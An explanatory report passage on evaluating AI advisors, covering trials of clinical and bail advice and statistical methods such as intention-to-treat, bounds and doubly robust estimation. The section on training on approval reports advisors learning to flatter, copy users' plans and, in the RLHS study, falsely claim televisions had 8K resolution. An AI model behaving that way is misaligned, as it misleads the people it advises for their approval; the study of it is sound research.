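|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts and less confident participants responded differently when the AI sometimes abstained, although the fall among the less confident could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort. The researchers see this as the mechanism behind the increase, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points.

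An extra switch didn't always help, because a participant who moved from one good answer to the other gained nothing. A switch rate still counts that move like any other. In an exploratory analysis, Wolczynski and colleagues found signs that abstaining also made the self-rated experts' final answers more accurate, so some of the extra switches probably helped.

The reasons an advisor gives can matter as much as its recommendation. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied reasons and recommendations separately. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then gave them eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors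 responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, but for reasons based on a competing value. The second appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite option. The third recommended the favoured option and appealed to the participant's own values.

When asked which advisor they would consult, participants chose the second 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. Ranking the advisors by how often they recommended what users already favoured would have put this one last. People may like having their own values used to challenge their plans. But nobody in the study acted on the advice, so Park and colleagues can't tell whether the most popular advisor was also the most useful.

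Participants became more cautious when they imagined giving the AI more control. In new situations, they declined all three advisors 12% of the time when the AI would only advise and 38% of the time when it would act for them.

### Training on approval and on hindsight

If developers train an advisor by rewarding it when people accept its advice, it may learn to please people instead of helping them. Suppose an advisor can read a clinician's draft plan and earns one point whenever she accepts a proposal. She accepts half of the proposals that contradict her, so contradicting her earns half a point on average, while repeating her plan earns a full point. The advisor does best by copying every draft, which gives it an acceptance rate of 100% but adds nothing to her plans. If the clinician has no plan yet, the advisor can raise acceptance by sounding certain and leaving out drawbacks.

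Some evidence suggests that flattery makes people more likely to follow advice. In the trial of personal advice, Luettgau and colleagues found no link between following advice and an overall measure of the model's sycophancy. But in a later exploratory analysis of individual behaviours, they found that people followed advice more often if the model had flattered them.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a closely related reward, the user's satisfaction at the end of the conversation. Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an evaluator compares two replies and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the one she prefers. She usually chooses before anyone has acted on the advice, so she has to predict how it will turn out, and the reply itself can make her too optimistic.

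In the main test, a customer asks a chatbot which of three products to buy. The chatbot can see each product's features but the customer can't. If she needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it, the truth will disappoint her, and a false answer will please her only until she gets the television home and finds that it lacks 8K.

The researchers scored buying nothing as 0 and buying a product without the required feature as −1. The score for a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 would score 0.8.

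Two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, were trained while a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared the conversations. When the simulated customers gave feedback immediately, their satisfaction rose during training but the true score fell. With Llama-2-7B, the true score ended below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the model falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution.

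Liang and colleagues then changed only the timing of the feedback. The simulated customer first made a choice and learned its result, such as whether the television had 8K resolution, and only then compared the conversations. With this hindsight, satisfaction and the true score rose during training, and the model's response correctly stated that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. Hindsight also improved the true score for restaurant recommendations and course advice. Liang and colleagues also report better results in a study with human participants.

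Simulated results remove the incentive to mislead as long as the chatbot's reply can't influence them, even if they are inaccurate, because a false promise then brings the chatbot no benefit once the customer learns the result. But an advisor trained on inaccurate simulations can still learn to recommend the wrong thing. A language model can easily predict that a customer who needed 8K will be unhappy without it, but it is much harder to predict what happens to a man with a swollen calf who goes home to rest. A clinic could train its advisor on real outcomes from the log instead, but the log has no outcomes for the proposals that clinicians rejected.

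## Comparing decisions made with and without the advice

Outcomes missing from a log matter less if researchers randomly withhold the advice in some cases and compare the results. They can randomise by case, by decision-maker or by site. This choice affects how many cases they need and how much of the advice reaches the group that isn't meant to have it.

### Cases, people or sites

Judges in Dane County received the risk assessment in randomly chosen bail cases, so the same judge decided some cases with it and others without. A strict judge is strict in both groups, so strictness can't distort the comparison.

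But a decision-maker may learn from the advised cases and apply the lesson to the unadvised ones. Korom and colleagues observed this kind of learning in their study of AI Consult at Penda Health, where the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. If those clinicians had had the tool at only half of their visits, they would probably have applied what they learned to the other half too, and a comparison of the two halves would have missed that benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that seeing the assessment in one case didn't affect the judge's later decisions. They analysed only first arrests, so the judge at least couldn't have remembered an earlier assessment of the same person.

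Randomising people keeps each person's learning inside one group, but it requires more cases. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, because a careful clinician has fewer failures across the board. Each extra patient of the same clinician therefore adds less information than a patient of a new one. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow:

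design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues planned the Nairobi trial with about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Their target of 9,000 patients would therefore have been as informative as 6,000 patients with independent outcomes.

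Randomising whole sites makes the problem worse. If the researchers had randomised Penda's 16 clinics, with about 580 patients each, the same ρ would have produced a design effect of about 4.3. Patients who share only a clinic are probably less alike than patients who share a clinician, so the true figure might have been lower. But with only eight clinics in each group, one unusual clinic could have skewed the result.

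### Contamination

Contamination happens when people in the group without advice receive it anyway. This makes the groups more alike, so the advice looks less effective than it is. If advice prevents one treatment failure per 100 patients, and clinicians in the group without advice see it at 10% of their visits, the measured difference will be 0.9 per 100.

Agweyu and colleagues used login accounts to restrict the tool to clinicians in the group assigned to use it. An error in the record software briefly gave some clinicians in the other group access, which led to 45 recorded violations. Clinicians from both groups also worked in the same buildings and could discuss their cases with each other.

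Earlier exposure to AI advice is harder to prevent. Penda had offered its clinicians a previous version of AI Consult on request since February 2024, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda introduced the newer version in January 2025, three months before the trial enrolled its first patient, so many clinicians in the group without the tool had probably already learned from AI feedback. If so, the trial measured the value of continued access, which may be smaller than the value of introducing the tool to clinicians who have never used AI advice.

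### Running the advisor unseen

Before a trial, a clinic can run the advisor for a few weeks without displaying its proposals. In early tests at Penda, AI Consult issued too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, and clinicians who see too many alerts can learn to ignore them. With the proposals hidden, Penda could have counted those alerts without bothering clinicians, though it couldn't have learned how clinicians would react.

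Running the AI without showing clinicians its proposals also indicates whether a trial is worth the effort. If proposals differ from clinicians' own decisions at only 2% of visits, a clinic that can follow only a few thousand patients would have little chance of detecting a benefit.

The period when the AI's proposals were hidden can't serve as the comparison group, because other things change over time. If a clinic recorded the proposals without showing them in the rainy season, then displayed them in the dry season, it might credit the advice with a fall in malaria caused by the change of season.

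Once the trial begins, the clinic can keep running the advisor in the group without advice but hide its output, so that the comparison can be restricted to disagreements.

### Assigned advice and used advice

Moving visits with unopened advice out of their assigned group can even make good advice look harmful. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 visits to each group. Clinicians open the advice for the 600 difficult patients and ignore it for the 400 simple ones:

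| Patients | Visits per group | Failures without advice | Failures with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult (advice opened if offered) | 600 | 60 | 48 |
| Simple (advice ignored) | 400 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 68 | 56 |

Treatment fails for 48 of the 600 patients (8%) whose clinicians opened the advice, and would have failed for 12 more without it. An evaluator who compared that 8% with the 6.8% failure rate among all patients in the group without the advice would wrongly conclude that the advice did harm.

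An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to advice with everyone assigned to none, and it gives the correct difference of 1.2 percentage points. This difference is the value of offering the advice, including on visits where nobody reads it.

To estimate the effect on visits where clinicians opened the advice, an evaluator can divide the overall difference between the groups by the share of visits where clinicians opened it. If the difference is 1.2 points and clinicians opened the advice at 60% of visits, the effect is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2 points. This works only if unopened advice has no effect. If clinicians in the group not offered the advice also use it at some visits, the evaluator divides by the difference between the two groups' shares instead.

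### Counting wrongful detentions

Comparing only missed court dates would favour judges who jail more people, so a trial of bail advice also has to count wrongful detentions, where the person jailed would have come to court and committed no crime if released. Nobody can identify these people, so counting them seems impossible.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that a randomised trial can still reveal how advice changes that number. Suppose that judges either release a defendant (*d* = 0) or detain him (*d* = 1), and let *Y*(0) = 1 if he would succeed after release. Each person who would succeed is either released or wrongfully detained. With the advice, that gives:

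Pr(*Y*(0) = 1) = Pr(*Y*(0) = 1, *D*(1) = 0) + Pr(*Y*(0) = 1, *D*(1) = 1)

Without the advice, it gives:

Pr(*Y*(0) = 1) = Pr(*Y*(0) = 1, *D*(0) = 0) + Pr(*Y*(0) = 1, *D*(0) = 1)

The left side is the same in both equations, because advice to a judge doesn't change how a person would behave if released. Subtracting one equation from the other therefore gives:

change in wrongful detentions = −(change in successful releases)

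Successful releases are visible in the court's files. Because chance formed the groups, the difference between them estimates the effect of the advice.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Judges alone release 750, of whom 600 succeed. Judges with advice release 780, of whom 630 succeed. The advice has added 30 successful releases, so it has spared 30 people a wrongful detention. The number of wrongful detentions in each group remains unknown, because it depends on how many of the 1,000 would have succeeded if released:

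| Would succeed if released | Wrongful detentions without advice | Wrongful detentions with advice | Spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 700 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 850 | 250 | 220 | 30 |

The first row is the lowest possible total, since 630 people did succeed. The last row is the highest, since 150 released people failed in each group. The success rate among released people rises only from 80% to 80.8%, so it would barely show the improvement.

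The figure of 30 is an estimate from two random groups, with a standard error of about 22, so a trial of this size couldn't rule out that the advice spared nobody.

In this example, wrongful releases stay at 150. If the judges with advice had released 790 people and 160 of them had failed, the advice would have prevented 30 wrongful detentions and caused 10 more wrongful releases. It would then be worth having only if a wrongful detention is more than a third as bad as a wrongful release.

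Researchers can use the method without knowing why the judge made each decision. This is a large advantage when she has seen or heard things that the files omit. The method's main weakness, which Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge, is that it defines a correct decision only by what would happen after release. If a man would commit a crime after release, the method counts bail as correct, even if he pays it, goes free and commits the crime.

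### The bail trial

In Dane County, the advice comes from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, and the judge had the same chance of seeing the assessment in each. About a quarter of the cases led to a new crime.

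The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when it was visible, with a standard error of 2.0 points. But the shares of mistaken decisions, unnecessary bail orders and releases followed by a crime didn't change significantly. One would expect this if the judge's changed decisions were wrong about as often as they were right. These are interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the full results could differ.

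Following the algorithm more often would probably not have helped. No group in the trial let the algorithm decide alone, and where it recommended release but the judge imposed bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved if released. The researchers therefore calculated the range of results that the data allow. Throughout that range, the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. They could show that the judge was better overall only if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a crime. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

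They also looked for cases where showing the assessment would help. The best rule they found, showing it only for people with high scores and a warning of violence, would have reduced mistaken decisions by about one percentage point.

### Treatment failure in Nairobi

The trial of AI Consult, sponsored by the health organisation PATH, ran in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. It randomly assigned 52 clinicians to use the tool and 51 to use the same record software without it. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a plan dated the month before enrolment began, lists return visits for unresolved problems and emergency care as outcomes.

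Neither the patients nor the research assistants who telephoned them knew which clinicians had the tool. Two Kenyan family physicians from a panel of six then judged each reported problem, also without knowing the clinician's group. If they couldn't agree, a third decided.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2%, 102 of 4,693 patients) than without it (2.0%, 94 of 4,654). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, at 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

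Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Two invented clinics show how an uneven spread of patients could cause it:

| Clinic | Failures with advice | Failures without advice |
|---|---|---|
| A (sicker patients) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| B (healthier patients) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

Advice lowers the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with advice because most of the advised patients went to clinic A, where failures are more common. The adjusted analysis avoids this error by giving each clinic and clinician a separate baseline, so it mainly compares patients within the same clinic.

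The real clinics were uneven too. The researchers had randomised clinicians in small blocks, which kept the two groups almost equal in size but didn't balance them within each clinic. Randomising separately within each clinic would have reduced the problem.

The adjusted figure is the better guide and was the main analysis. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than 14 separate successes would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The confidence interval also includes the possibility of no effect.

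Missing patients add a little more doubt. Researchers couldn't reach 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. If treatment failed for a fifth of them, the tool's estimated benefit would shrink by about one failure per 1,000 patients. The analysis also left out 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups and 254 who saw several clinicians from one group. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept them, since a clinician may call in a colleague because a case is going badly. But the 254 were split almost evenly between the groups (130 and 124), so leaving them out probably made little difference.

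The adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer failures per 1,000. Detecting five fewer would take about 33,000 patients, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes and assuming the same design effect.

Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without. Simulations indicated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up with little treatment, so even much better clinical reasoning may hardly change what happens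 to patients.

### Better notes and red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, clinicians had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. These differences are clear, but the software let clinicians copy parts of the tool's suggestions into the notes, so some of the improvement may be in the wording rather than the care.

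The researchers found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. But spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, while running the language model cost about $0.04.

The panel separately examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed most of these alerts at least in part, yet the panel called only 28.4% of their responses "justified" and the rest "not justified".

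The 71.6% covers every decision to follow or not follow an alert, so it is not the share of rejections that were mistakes. The paper gives no criteria for what the panel counted as justified. Clinicians rejected only 232 alerts outright, so even if all of those rejections were unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed the advice fully or partly. The panel may have objected to clinicians following only part of some good advice, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

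### The earlier study at Penda

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it. The tool prevented a treatment error in about 7 of every 100 visits.

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Both found better ratings from physicians who read the notes, but neither found a clear benefit to patients. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients with the tool and 4.3% without it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

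The earlier figures also help explain the gap. If preventing an error in 7 of every 100 visits is a 13% reduction, the raters must have found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet fewer than 5% of those patients said they weren't feeling better, so most of the errors had no effect that a follow-up call could detect.

The rollout also differed between the two studies. Penda encouraged clinicians to use the tool during the earlier study, and the tool's effect grew once that campaign began. The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice. The earlier study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and the campaign, so a clinic that installs only the software may gain less.

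Nearly all of the earlier study's researchers came from Penda or OpenAI, whose model powers the tool. This is a reason to give more weight to the later trial. The designs were similar, since Korom and colleagues say in a 2026 abstract that they assigned clinicians to the tool by block randomisation. They also had language models grade the visits. Grading by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while grading by physicians showed 13% fewer. A model may rate notes more highly when a similar model has shaped them, so automated grading could exaggerate the value of advice.

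### Two verdicts on the same plans

The raters in both Penda studies read about patients they had never met. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined the patients first. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each of the 660 patients saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model, and revised the plan. The model was GPT-4, according to the team's replication files (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2026).

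A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently. Later, the physician graded the health worker's two plans without knowing which was the revised one. For the first few weeks, a software error always put the original plan first, so the researchers used only the grades for the 491 later patients.

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. After 95% of visits, they said that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that figure by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a medication or a care instruction, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

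Laboratory results gave the researchers a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. They offered tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the health worker had asked for one:

| Condition | Needless test in plan: original | Needless test in plan: revised | Positive case missed: original | Positive case missed: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 52.2% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
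| Urinary tract infection | 7.1% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Anaemia | 8.2% | 13.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

A test counts as "needless" here if it was negative or the patient had no relevant symptoms, although a doctor can have good reasons to order a test that turns out negative. The advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests and add others, but it didn't help them find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. They added a net 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive.

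The researchers also asked three academic physicians to grade the plans for 59 patients from the written records alone. The share of plans in which these reviewers found errors was 15.8 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined the same patients reported a fall of only 3.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The gap between the two assessments seems to come mainly from patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic reviewers may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians in the clinic may have known that the treatment was unlikely to work for those patients.

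There were only 59 patients, chosen partly because their original plans had received poor grades, so the size of the disagreement is uncertain. The disagreement is still a reason for caution about the higher ratings for notes at Penda, since those ratings also came from people who had only the written record.

The study has no group of health workers who revised their plans without advice, so it can't show how much of the change came from correcting hasty first drafts. Hasty drafts would make the advice look better than it was, so they can't explain why the physicians saw so little improvement. A more serious limit is that the health workers never treated anyone, so the patients' outcomes can't show which plan would have worked better.

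To examine why so many changes produced so little improvement, Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to compare each recommendation with the physician's plan. The advice contained an average of 3.8 suggested changes per patient. About 53% of them would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they were barely able to tell them apart. Giving the advising model the physician's description of the symptoms improved its advice on laboratory tests, but the advice still included more than one change per patient that the physician's plan didn't support.

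## Estimating the value of rejected advice from the log

In the running example, the advisor contradicted the decision-maker in 2,000 of 10,000 cases, and she rejected its proposal in 1,000 of them. Suppose that 780 of those 1,000 cases ended well. The log doesn't show how many would have ended well if she had followed the advice. The forgone value of the rejected advice is the average difference between the two:

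forgone value = E[*Y*(*R*) − *Y*(*D*) | proposal rejected]

*Y*(*R*) is the outcome under the advisor's recommendation and *Y*(*D*) is the outcome under her own choice. She would have done better by following the advice if the forgone value is positive, and worse if it is negative.

### Bounds from the log alone

Following all 1,000 rejected proposals would have produced between 0 successes, if every one had failed, and 1,000, if every one had worked, compared with the 780 that actually occurred. The forgone value therefore lies between (0 − 780) / 1,000 and (1,000 − 780) / 1,000, or between −78 and +22 points. Across all 10,000 cases, persuading her to accept every proposal could raise the overall success rate by at most 2.2 points or lower it by as much as 7.8 points.

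The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for data with missing outcomes. When a yes-or-no outcome is missing in every case, as it is here, the bounds are 100 percentage points apart. A longer log doesn't narrow them, because each new rejection adds another missing outcome. To narrow them, the evaluator has to assume something about the missing outcomes.

### One assumption about similar cases

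The evaluator does know what happened when the decision-maker followed the advisor. Of those 1,000 cases, 900 ended well. If the rejected proposals would have worked just as often, their forgone value would be 90 − 78 = +12 points. But perhaps she followed the advice mainly in easy cases. Suppose the log separates simple cases from complex ones:

| Cases | Followed | Ended well | Rejected | Ended well |
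|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 800 | 760 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Complex | 200 | 140 (70%) | 600 | 420 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 1,000 | 780 (78%) |

If the rejected proposals had succeeded at the same rates as the followed ones, 0.95 × 400 + 0.70 × 600 = 800 of the rejected cases would have ended well. This lowers the estimated forgone value from +12 points to +2.

Two complex cases with identical notes can still differ. For example, the decision-maker may have rejected a proposal because the patient looked frail, without recording that reason. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, allow for such hidden differences but limit their size. For advice, this means assuming that among cases with the same recorded facts, the rejected proposals would have succeeded at a rate within δ of the rate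 for the followed ones.

The evaluator has to choose δ and defend it. In the table, complexity lowers the expected success of the advice from 90% where she followed it to 80% where she rejected it. An evaluator who thinks all the unrecorded facts together matter no more than complexity can set δ at 10 points. The rejected proposals would then have succeeded in 85% to 100% of simple cases and 60% to 80% of complex ones, or in 700 to 880 of the 1,000 cases. This puts the forgone value between −8 and +10 points, a range of 18 points instead of 100.

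The upper and lower limits don't have to match. Suppose the evaluator also believes that the decision-maker's unrecorded knowledge never leads her to reject better proposals than those she follows in similar cases. The rejected proposals would then have succeeded no more often than the followed ones, and the range becomes −8 to +2 points.

She can also calculate how large δ would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The estimate of +2 points stops favouring the advice once δ reaches 2 points. Rambachan and colleagues call this value the breakdown level. They used it to study personal loans at a large Australian bank, where a default is visible only if the bank approved the loan and the applicant took it. If hidden differences are ignored, a credit score appears more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for that gap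 to disappear, so that people who know the bank can judge whether differences of that size are plausible.

Other methods assume a limit on how strongly hidden facts could have influenced the decision, rather than on how much the outcomes could differ. Rambachan and colleagues argue that a limit on influence is harder to judge, especially when several people shape a decision, as the bank and the applicant do.

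### Inverse propensity weighting

An evaluator doesn't need such assumptions if the advisor chooses its recommendations at random. Suppose doctors consider both a scan (option A) and a blood test (option B) acceptable for a swollen calf. For each of 1,000 patients, the clinic's software recommends A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and it logs those probabilities. It recommends A for 900 patients, of whom 720 do well, and B for 100, of whom 84 do well.

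Inverse propensity weighting uses this log to estimate what would happen under a different rule for making recommendations. It gives more weight to recommendations that the new rule would make more often. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is:

estimated success rate = (1/*n*) Σ [π(*Rᵢ* | *Xᵢ*) / *p*(*Rᵢ* | *Xᵢ*)] × *Yᵢ*

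*Xᵢ* again stands for the recorded facts, here about patient *i*. The old rule made recommendation *Rᵢ* with probability *p*, and the new rule would make it with probability π.

If the new rule always recommends B, each B case has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each A case has a weight of 0. The estimate is 84 × 10 / 1,000, or 84%. If the rule always recommends A, the estimate is 720 × (1/0.9) / 1,000, or 80%. These estimates equal the success rates of the two groups because the chance of each recommendation was the same for every patient. The weights change the answer if, for example, the software recommends B more often to sicker patients.

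B appears to be 4 points better, but 100 cases are too few to be confident of that. The standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +12. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting a 4-point difference takes about 3,200 patients if the software recommends each option half the time. If it recommends B to only a tenth of them, the number rises to about 8,900. Recommending B to fewer patients limits the harm if B turns out to be worse, but the clinic then takes much longer to find out which option is better.

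### Recommending B and doing B

The 84% is the success rate after a recommendation of B, whatever the clinician then did. If she ordered the blood test for 60 of those 100 patients and a scan for the other 40, the 84 successes include patients who had the scan. The 84% therefore estimates the success rate if the advisor recommended B to everyone and clinicians kept responding as they do now.

Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, separates the two parts of this result. The first part is how people respond to a recommendation, and the second is how well each choice works:

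success after recommending *r* = Σ Pr(*D* = *d* | *R* = *r*) × Pr(*Y* = 1 | *D* = *d*)

The sum runs over the possible choices *d*, and an evaluator would calculate it separately for each kind of patient. Suppose clinicians choose B for 60% of patients when the advisor recommends B and for 10% when it recommends A. If all patients are alike, success rates of 79.2% for doing A and 87.2% for doing B would produce the logged rates of 80% when A is recommended and 84% when B is. Doing B instead of A then raises the success rate by 8 percentage points, but recommending B instead of A raises it by only 4, because the recommendation changes the choice for only half of the patients.

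A less effective option may therefore be the better one to recommend if people are more likely to accept it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) models people who sometimes follow an algorithm and otherwise keep to their usual practice. Suppose usual practice succeeds in 78% of cases. An unfamiliar treatment would succeed in 90%, but clinicians would accept it only 20% of the time. A familiar one would succeed in 86%, and they would accept it 80% of the time. Recommending the unfamiliar treatment gives 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 78 = 80.4% success, and recommending the familiar one gives 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 78 = 84.4%.

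The mismatch between who responds and who benefits can also be larger for some groups than others. Zhou examined reminders to renew food assistance in the United States. Among nonwhite recipients, there was less overlap between the people who would benefit most and those who responded, so choosing whom to remind without considering fairness could widen gaps in who received the assistance.

Zhou's method assumes that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision and that people will respond to future recommendations as they did to past ones. The second assumption is reasonable for small changes to an advisor. Clinicians who saw B recommended for one patient in ten might respond differently to that recommendation if the software made it for every patient.

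### The doubly robust estimator

An evaluator can use the same weighting on the decision-maker's choices to estimate what following the advisor's proposals would have achieved. In the running example, she followed the proposal in 800 of 1,200 simple disagreements, so each followed simple case has a weight of 1,200/800 = 1.5. She followed it in 200 of 800 complex ones, so each of those has a weight of 4. Following all 2,000 proposals would have produced an estimated 760 × 1.5 + 140 × 4 = 1,700 successes. She had 900 successes from the proposals she did follow, which leaves 800 for the ones she rejected. This matches the earlier estimate, so the forgone value is again +2 points.

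Real logs contain many more facts than whether a case is simple, so the evaluator needs statistical models. One model could predict the outcome of following the advice, and another the probability that the decision-maker follows it. Either could be wrong. The doubly robust estimator uses both, and calculates this for each case:

*m*(*x*) + [*F* / *e*(*x*)] × [*Y* − *m*(*x*)]

Here *m*(*x*) is the predicted chance of success if she follows the advice, and *e*(*x*) is the predicted chance that she follows it. *F* is 1 if she followed it and 0 if she didn't, so the second term is zero for rejected proposals. The average over all cases estimates what the success rate would have been if she had followed every proposal.

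The first term is a prediction, and the second corrects it using the cases where the advice was followed and the outcome is known. If the predictions are right, their errors average zero among similar cases, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the weighted errors in the followed cases represent the errors in all cases, so the correction removes any bias in the predictions.

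In the example, suppose a poor outcome model predicts 80% success for every case, and a poor propensity model gives her a 50% chance of following every proposal:

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Predicted successes | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,700 | 0 | 1,700 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,600 | +100 | 1,700 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,700 | 0 | 1,700 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1,600 | +200 | 1,800 |

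In the second row, the poor outcome model predicts 640 successes in the 800 simple cases where the advice was followed, 120 fewer than the actual 760. In the 200 complex cases where it was followed, the model predicts 160, 20 more than the actual 140. The correction is therefore 120 × 1.5 − 20 × 4 = 100. With both models wrong, the estimate is 100 successes too high, and the forgone value rises from +2 points back to the misleading +12.

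*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied this technique to logged decisions and observed that evaluators can usually model the past decision rule quite well. Software's decision rule is probably easier to model than a doctor's. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015), a fuller treatment, showed that the estimates are accurate if either model is good, even if imperfect. In its tests, the estimates also varied less by chance than those of existing methods.

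The estimator does not correct for a confounder missing from the log, such as frailty, because leaving it out can make both models wrong at once.

### Options nobody chose

Weighting works only if, for each kind of case, the old rule had some chance of choosing every option the new rule might choose. This is called the overlap condition.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are pregnant, and the old rule never recommended option B to them. Among the other 800, B would succeed 84% of the time. The weighted estimate for recommending B to everyone is 0.84 × 800 / 1,000, or about 67%, because the formula adds nothing for the pregnant patients and so counts them all as failures. The true figure could be anywhere from 67% to 87%. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that a log with such gaps can drastically mislead an algorithm that learns from it. The evaluator can exclude the pregnant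 patients, but her estimate then applies only to the others.

Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. If the software recommends B to only 1% of pregnant patients, each of those cases has a weight of 100, and a single bad outcome can noticeably change the estimate.

Most advisors violate the overlap condition because they always give the same recommendation for the same facts. Zhou points out that separating response from benefit makes this less of a problem. Clinicians don't always agree with the advisor, so the log may contain patients who had a blood test even though the software recommended a scan. The evaluator can use their outcomes to learn how well the test works. She still has to guess how clinicians would respond to a recommendation the software has never made for such patients, but she doesn't also have to guess the medical outcome.

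A fixed rule may also make a comparison possible. Suppose the software recommends a scan whenever a risk score reaches 50. Patients with scores of 49 and 51 are nearly identical but receive different recommendations, so their outcomes can be compared. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) develops an estimator that uses cases near such boundaries, so it works even when the old rule involved no randomness. Without further assumptions, though, we can learn little from these cases about patients with a score of 10.

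A more reliable solution is to build some randomness into the rule from the start. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) cites work by Kilbertus and colleagues showing that a rule with no randomness may prevent later rules from ever becoming optimal, and that a rule that explores lets evaluators find the best one.

Wei then calculated how much a decision-maker should explore. In the simplest version, a lender can't tell applicants apart and doesn't know what share will repay. If the lender values early profits more than later ones, it should start leniently and stop lending for good once repayments look bad enough. An unlucky start can then make it reject applicants who would have been profitable, and it will never find out. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should always leave some chance of accepting each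 applicant.

### Missing propensities and missing facts

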